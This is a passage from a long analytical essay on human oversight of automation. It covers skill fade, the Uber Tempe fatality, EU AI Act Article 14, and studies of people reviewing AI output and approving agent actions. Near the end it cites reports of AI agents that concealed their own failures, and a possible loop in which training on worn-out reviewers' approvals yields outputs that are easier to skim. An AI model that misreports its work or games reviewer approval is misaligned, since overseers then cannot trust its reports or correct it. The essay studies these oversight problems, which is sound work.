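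After AI arrived at the Polish centres, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, which in effect was scheduled manual work. If AI did cause the fall, this much manual work was not enough to prevent it. Reporting each doctor's results with the AI off might help more, because it would give doctors a reason to keep searching carefully.

Simulators can provide practice that would be too rare or dangerous to get in real work. If five crews share a plant whose controller fails once a week, each crew gets about ten real takeovers a year. If the firm improves the controller so that it fails once a year, each crew gets one takeover every five years, and the rest of its practice has to come from training. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

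The simulator doesn't always have to be expensive. Bainbridge matched the equipment to what the operator has to learn:

| What the operator has to learn | What is good enough |
|---|---|
| How the process basically behaves | A very simple simulator |
| Fast, accurate control | A simulator that closely copies the real plant |
| Faults visible on a steady display | Still pictures of the control panel |
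| Faults that show up as changes over time | A simulator that runs in time |
| Faults that nobody has foreseen | Practice in general problem-solving, since nobody can simulate them |

The last row is the hardest to provide for. Even a fault that engineers can predict may be impossible to simulate properly if nobody has seen how the plant behaves during it. Bainbridge therefore wanted training in general strategies, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that some airlines have added simulator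 programmes to improve manual skills, but gives no results for them.

Designers can also reduce how much skill a takeover needs. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge wanted the plant to do it automatically. Where operators have minutes to respond, she suggested drilling a few responses until they can do them without thinking, which gives them time to work out what to do next. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

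In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again, having dropped it some years earlier. The navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and uses it to calculate the ship's position. The method is slow and needs a clear sky, but it doesn't depend on satellites, radio stations or the ship's speed log, so it can check all of them independently. The *Royal Majesty* drifted about half a mile an hour, so its error would have been about 8 miles by dawn on the second day. A competent star sight could have revealed the error if the sky was clear.

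Teaching celestial navigation at the academy is unlikely to be enough. It consists mostly of procedure and calculation, the kind of skill that faded within four months in the 1971 study, and an officer might not need it for years. Marine Link argues that officers stay proficient in any method of navigation only if they practise it routinely, but offers no evidence on how well officers who took the new course remember what they learned. Lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem on the *Royal Majesty* either, since her officers knew how to read the Loran-C but neglected it. Requiring officers to take a sight on every clear evening and compare it with the GPS position would maintain both the skill and the habit of checking.

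## Responsibility without the means to act

Some failures leave even a well-practiced operator too little information or time to prevent harm, but the operator may still get the blame as the last person at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation.

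Elish, an anthropologist, develops the idea from two accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

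On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring. Their control sticks weren't linked, so neither could feel the other pushing the opposite way. The stall warning also misled them, because it went silent when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on that model but had not yet replaced this aircraft's. American headlines nevertheless focused on the pilots.

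Elish thinks the way regulators approve autopilots encourages this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the takeover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display showed that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians could not know otherwise until patients complained of pain. By the time the press covered the accidents, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. She infers that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

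Three cases can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But her point about timing is persuasive, because a reporter can identify the person at the controls on the first day, while investigators may take a year to find a design fault.

### Duties that remain

Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators accept responsibility when they take the job, and automation does not remove it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Elish cites the rule as evidence that responsibility stayed with pilots while control moved to computers. But the rule also gives pilots authority, and they still control some risks because they can switch off the autopilot or refuse to take off.

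Elish concedes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

The two positions conflict less when we ask what each person could have done. On the *Royal Majesty*, the poor displays that Lützhöft and Dekker criticise excuse much of what the second officer missed, but not his false report of a buoy. On the *John S. McCain*, the helmsman could not have known that his steering had moved to another console, but the captain had chosen the small bridge team. A professional duty is fair when the person has the means to fulfil it. Duties such as watching a reliable machine for hours are harder to judge, because people can perform them at any given moment but not continuously.

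### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel as safety operator.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator's job. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control to prevent a collision. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

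| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
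| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

Video showed that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said that, while the programme played, she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber's employees. The phone was out of the camera's view, but the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her.

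An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded in time to the alert, which came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and doing so would have given her more warning than the alert did.

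The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators regularly met such pedestrians. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. If a crash still looked unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe. Braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g from the moment it predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach that level.

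Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the car also stopped in time or slowed sharply in an independent British test with a dummy.

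About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had caught 18 people breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew of the problem. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from Vasquez's last trip would on average have found her looking down in three or four. In late 2017, the company had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

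The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's light oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign legal blame. Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, which fits Elish's prediction about early judgments. Only Vasquez was charged, with negligent homicide, in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

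Vasquez's case is therefore not purely one of a moral crumple zone. She had a clear view, enough time and a working brake, and she broke a rule she could have followed. The NTSB described her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since a person may choose to watch a programme because the car has driven well for months. The concept fits the distribution of blame better than her conduct. Uber could have prevented the death in several ways that didn't depend on anybody's attention at the time of the crash, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

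### What real oversight needs

To oversee a machine, a person needs information about what it is doing, time to respond, the competence to judge, and the authority to stop it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which adds the state of the overseer.

| What the overseer needs | Nearest condition in Sterz's list | The operator in Tempe |
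|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks) | Clear view of the road, but no useful alert |
| Time | Not listed separately | 2 to 4 seconds if she was watching |
| Competence | Epistemic access | Three weeks' training and 73 trips round the route |
| Authority to stop | Causal power (the means to intervene) | Could take over by braking or steering |
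| Fitness for the task | Self-control | Neither fatigue nor drugs played a part |
| Motivation | Fitting intentions | Lacking, and rarely checked |

Vasquez met the first four conditions on paper, so the arrangement would have passed a checklist that covered only those. Motivation is harder to design for and depends partly on the work. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked people with the relevant expertise to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops were small and collected opinions rather than measuring accuracy, but they illustrate how an employer can appoint a competent overseer and then allow too little time for the job.

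Authority also has levels. Vasquez could stop the car, but she couldn't restore the second operator or turn on the Volvo's emergency braking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system, and people in the compliance layer enforce rules. In Tempe, the real-time layer was one distracted person. A systemic overseer could have noticed that operators kept meeting pedestrians the software wasn't built to expect, and a regulator could have asked how Uber kept its operators attentive. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an operator in the seat isn't enough.

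*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adds a distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the system cannot produce a result without them, and a switch if the system carries on by default and they can only change or stop it. The change from gate to switch comes between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Vasquez was a switch for ordinary driving, but once a crash looked unavoidable, the car would not brake hard unless she did it, which made her a gate for the most urgent action. A designer who asked what would happen if the operator did nothing would have found this before the crash.

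After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and also notify a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB said these changes began to address the weaknesses. By then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so its results are weak evidence of how the arrangement would work in faster traffic.

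### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these conditions into law for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and exam grading. Article 14 requires providers, the firms that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to:

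- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

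These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 covers information, competence and authority well. It says little about time, and its treatment of automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned participants in their gauge experiment, but those with a steadily reliable computer still missed many of its failures. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, so a firm could provide every listed ability without knowing whether its overseers use them.

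### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. He says people often can't provide the oversight these policies require, and the promise of a human check makes flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then adopt a system they could not otherwise defend and blame the overseer when it goes wrong. The policies Green describes create Elish's crumple zone in advance, rather than after an accident.

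One reply to Green is that a rule can require oversight to work. Baum and Laux read the legal duty as requiring overseers to be prepared and able to intervene, so a firm that appoints a powerless overseer has broken the rule. This answers Green only if someone tests the overseers before the system goes into use, because otherwise the breach comes to light after the harm.

Another reply is that an imperfect check is better than none, but this depends on whether the agency would have used the algorithm without the check. In an invented example, officials handling 10,000 benefit claims make 50 harmful mistakes. An algorithm would make 100, and human reviewers would catch 30 of those, leaving 70. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, the reviewers prevent 30 mistakes. If it adopts the algorithm only because the law lets it rely on reviewers, the rule adds 20 mistakes. Measuring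 the reviewers' accuracy alone can't show which case applies, because that depends on how agencies decide whether to use algorithms.

The layers that Gaube and colleagues propose could also answer Green, since they spread responsibility beyond one reviewer, but this reply moves towards his own proposal. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Similarly, the NTSB recommended in 2019 that Arizona require developers to apply before testing cars on public roads and explain how they would manage inattentive operators. A group of experts would evaluate the plan before the state issued a permit.

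## How far the lessons hold for people who review AI

Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Studies of people reviewing AI are recent and cover few kinds of work, so researchers often reason from older automation instead. The argument from history has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier automated systems failed because of poorly planned divisions of labour between people and machines.
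2. People who review the work of AI systems are in a similar position.
3. The remedies for the earlier failures should therefore help people who review AI.

*Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017) quotes a popular version of the first premise from the design researcher Don Norman. Norman blames the practice of giving people whatever tasks are left over after automation, because it makes them stay alert for hours and act as precisely as a machine.

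The cases from ships and factories support a weaker premise. On the *Royal Majesty*, a cable came loose and two manufacturers interpreted a data standard differently. Better planning of the officers' work would not have prevented either problem, though it might have helped them notice the result. Poor division of labour better explains why people missed a fault than why it occurred. Accident files also leave out the voyages on which the same arrangement worked, and Collins himself acknowledges that better overall performance may justify sudden failures.

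The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the remedies worked in the older settings. The evidence for this is uneven. Shared pay and responsibility coincided with much better results on the Durham coal faces, but Princess Cruises reported no results from its handover checklists. Recommending a remedy for AI doesn't make up for a lack of testing on ships.

### Where reviewers resemble operators

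An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. The person who set the task usually reviews the result and may have to approve steps along the way. This is supervisory control, and it leaves the person with the two jobs Bainbridge described, checking the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the overseer of an agent is often also its user. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, which requires following plans, commands and text that an agent may produce faster than anyone can read.

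People also seem to check a system less once it has been working well, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided to hand the task over once it was doing well. Others checked less when they were short of time or when little was at stake. Moray and Inagaki would call some of this sensible, since checking takes time and effort. But several people realised how little they had checked only when an output turned out to be plainly wrong.

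Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, and these requests have become a burden. Some agents have a setting that approves everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

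An AI agent's permission requests resemble the *Viking Sky*'s routine alarms more than an alarm flood, because they come during normal work and nearly all of them are harmless. Incident reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, since nobody reports the sessions in which it did no harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle these requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that learned from past approvals to ask less often could therefore be learning from poor decisions the user made when tired.

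Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for the job. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding was getting rusty because AI now wrote everything. The colonoscopy studies do not establish whether such a loss is real or how long it lasts.

### Where they differ

An autopilot gives the same rudder order whenever it receives the same readings in the same mode, but an AI model can answer the same request differently each time. Gaube and colleagues add that AI systems are opaque, that their performance can drift, and that developers release them after shorter development periods. So a reviewer can't easily compile the list of common faults that makes a process "understood" in the sense used for car plants, and a good answer yesterday is weaker evidence that today's will be good.

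In Parasuraman's gauge experiment, people caught more failures when the computer's reliability kept changing. AI models may not have the same effect on reviewers, because their answers can vary in wording while their error rate stays steady. A reviewer can also ask the model the same question twice. If the question has one right answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. Matching answers don't prove the model is right, because it may have repeated a mistake.

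AI output can also come with a persuasive explanation, whereas the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed a wrong position without giving any reason to believe it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer was accurate. They also cite cases of agents whose reports concealed the agents' own failures. Someone who reads an explanation closely can find a bad step in it, but the explanation isn't an independent check, because the same system produced it and the answer.

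Some differences favour the reviewer. Unlike a moving ship, a proposed change to a program can usually wait. Developers can test it first and undo it later. These advantages disappear when an agent deletes files or makes payments as it works.

### Output that arrives faster than people can read it

The best field evidence on speed comes from one software company, whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can inspect, and merging makes it part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

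| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a request, in lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

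Output per developer slightly more than doubled, but not all of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they used AI, and with coworkers in the same months, and cautiously estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also put no limit on spending on the tools, which makes it a favourable case.

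Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The amount of careful review hardly changed as the work grew, which suggests it was already near its limit.

The share of requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of faults, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. There may also be faults that nobody has found, since people reverse a change only after noticing a problem. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They call the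 merge rate essentially flat, but the share of requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

Other studies of software give a mixed picture of how closely people look at AI-written code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from all five agents it studied were merged faster on average than those from human authors, but that those from four of the agents drew more comments.

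*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Colleagues reviewed AI-written requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor suitable weight. For people who run fleets of agents, the share of requests with a human review fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's requests in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so their low review rate partly reflects who they are and where they work.

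### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes and can also spoil its correct answers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review removes *e* × *h* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *o*:

errors after review = *e* − *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

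Review therefore reduces errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*. The table uses an invented reviewer who catches half the errors (*h* = 0.5) and spoils one correct output in 100 (*o* = 0.01).

| Machine's errors per 100 outputs | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
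| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.49 |

The same reviewer removes about two-fifths of the worst machine's errors, but almost none from a machine that errs twice in 100. With the best machine, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The break-even error rate is *o* ÷ (*h* + *o*), just under 2 per cent here.

Equivalently, *h* ÷ *o* must exceed (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. If it errs 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. So a better machine needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, just as Bainbridge thought a better controller needed a more skilled operator.

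Few studies measure both *h* and *o*. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes close, using an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts rated 12 videos alone, then saw the system's scores and indicated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points, and had told the experts that the system could be wrong but not that errors had been planted. The experts flagged 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores.

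If experts like these changed every score they flagged, and always corrected the wrong ones, review would help only where the system was wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.54). This is a rough guide, because an expert who flags a score but disagrees only slightly may leave it unchanged, which would lower both *h* and *o*. Real errors may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, which were large and which the researchers kept only if a viewer could verify them from the video.

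The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, the break-even rate for the hypothetical reviewer drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. That can justify checking a very good system for a few dangerous kinds of mistake. The condition also leaves out the reviewer's time, which would raise the break-even rate.

Both *h* and *o* can vary for the same reviewer. Vigilance research suggests that people need more evidence before reporting an error when errors are rare, which would lower both. The reviewer's effort also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model checked 25 faulty drafts of company financial figures at each of several levels of effort. It caught none of the faults without looking anything up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with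 nine.

On those figures, a reviewer with nine faulty drafts and time for nine lookups will catch about three faults by checking each draft once, but only one by checking a single draft thoroughly. Checking each draft once can therefore be the best use of limited time, even though it misses about two-thirds of the faults. The test covers one AI model with planted faults and, according to the paper, provides no direct evidence about people.

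A fixed division of labour can go out of date as the system improves. If the error rate started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the invented reviewer would stop helping after about two years and four months, and nobody would notice without measuring. But people may also give a better system harder work, which would keep its error rate up. An organisation therefore has to measure *e*, *h* and *o* again whenever the system or its tasks change. It also needs an independent way to identify wrong outputs, because a reviewer's record doesn't include the errors the reviewer missed.

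### Comparing the team with the machine alone

If the formula is right, adding a person to an AI system should sometimes make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

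People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The outcome depended mostly on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

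Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference, because the AI was equally accurate at both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate, *e* in the formula, was 27 per cent in both tasks. People's changes raised the number of errors per 100 answers by four for the hotel reviews and lowered it by 17 for the birds. If, for example, people had corrected a fifth of the AI's mistakes about hotel reviews, they must also have changed about 13 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

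Generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the finding depends on lightly reviewed AI work.

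These averages don't settle whether a person should oversee a particular system, because results varied widely between experiments. An average is also a poor guide to rare, severe errors, which are often the reason for having an overseer. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, the useful comparison may be with people working alone.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without, whether people and AI together were compared with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call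 this finding exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. It is still the best support so far for planning who does what, instead of having AI do everything and a person approve it.

Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This could mean explanations help people judge the answers, or only that they persuade people to accept a system that is usually right. Testing people with planted errors that have equally good explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

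### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue most strongly that Bainbridge's ironies apply to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the attention, judgment and skill that oversight requires. Their paper reviews existing research and adds no new experiment.

Much of the cited evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not people who review AI output for a living. Someone who checks code line by line every day may keep more skill than someone who never reads it. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that heavy use of AI may leave people worse at reviewing it.

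Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that had no equivalent on the *Royal Majesty*, where missing the GPS receiver's errors did not make them harder to spot later. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training treats each approval as a success, the next version may produce more like them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not shown that it happens with agents.

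They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary but doubt that any interface can make up for hours of approving requests.

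The last objection is that AI systems will become so well behaved that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that training on the approval of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse. The objection is stronger than they allow, because under the review formula, once errors are rare enough, having a person review every output does more harm than good, even if the system is imperfect. But somebody still has to establish that errors are that rare and keep checking that they stay that way.

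### Design rules that people have tried with AI

The rule with the clearest support is that machines should make their failures obvious. In a controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that passed the checks. People readily found the faults that the checks exposed. They often missed the others, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the fault.

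Passing the checks reassured the reviewers, much as a steady radar map reassured the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. But a designer can make a fault visible only if some check detects it. The practical lesson is to spend more effort writing checks for each task, and to show the reviewer what the checks did not cover.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) partly tested independent checks, using AI systems as the checkers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93, so the errors they missed only partly overlapped. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where the researcher had deleted information from the paper. The systems were not independent in practice on this kind of error, and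 adding another similar checker might not have helped.

Litvak did not count false alarms, so the trial measures something like *h* but not *o*. Pooling the flags from several systems raises both. If five systems each wrongly and independently flagged 2 per cent of sound passages, together they would flag nearly 10 per cent, and someone would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. The software company that He and colleagues studied sends most of its AI-written code to AI reviewers, but their study doesn't establish whether the reviewers share the writers' blind spots.

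Dong and colleagues used planted errors to measure the experts' performance. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to plant errors routinely and to give anyone who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Neither paper tests whether this keeps people alert over months, and Bainbridge's worry that operators would stop trusting the system remains unanswered.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Dong's experts did this, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points when they revised their scores with the system's help. The study had no comparison group that saw the system's scores first, so the order may not have mattered. The system's average error was only 0.55, but the researcher who set the reference scores had seen its comments, which favours the system.

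One long trial has tested the rule that the tasks automation leaves to people should make a workable job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors read logs of conversations between an AI assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to follow as they happened.

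The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' feedback so far to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with each other. They hardly discussed a feature for saving conversations until later, and one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues in person. The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, because the researchers had revised the assistant only once. The workers at GM's Trenton plant had given up on their quality charts for a similar reason.

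The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can suggest which problems matter but not how large they are. It measured how the tutors experienced the job, not how many errors they caught. A more interesting job may not improve oversight, although people who think their work makes no difference have little reason to do it carefully.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed a fault in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where their judgments differ, but that someone responsible for the system has to set the standard. Until someone does, nobody can say which outputs count as errors, so *e*, *h* and *o* have no definite values to measure.
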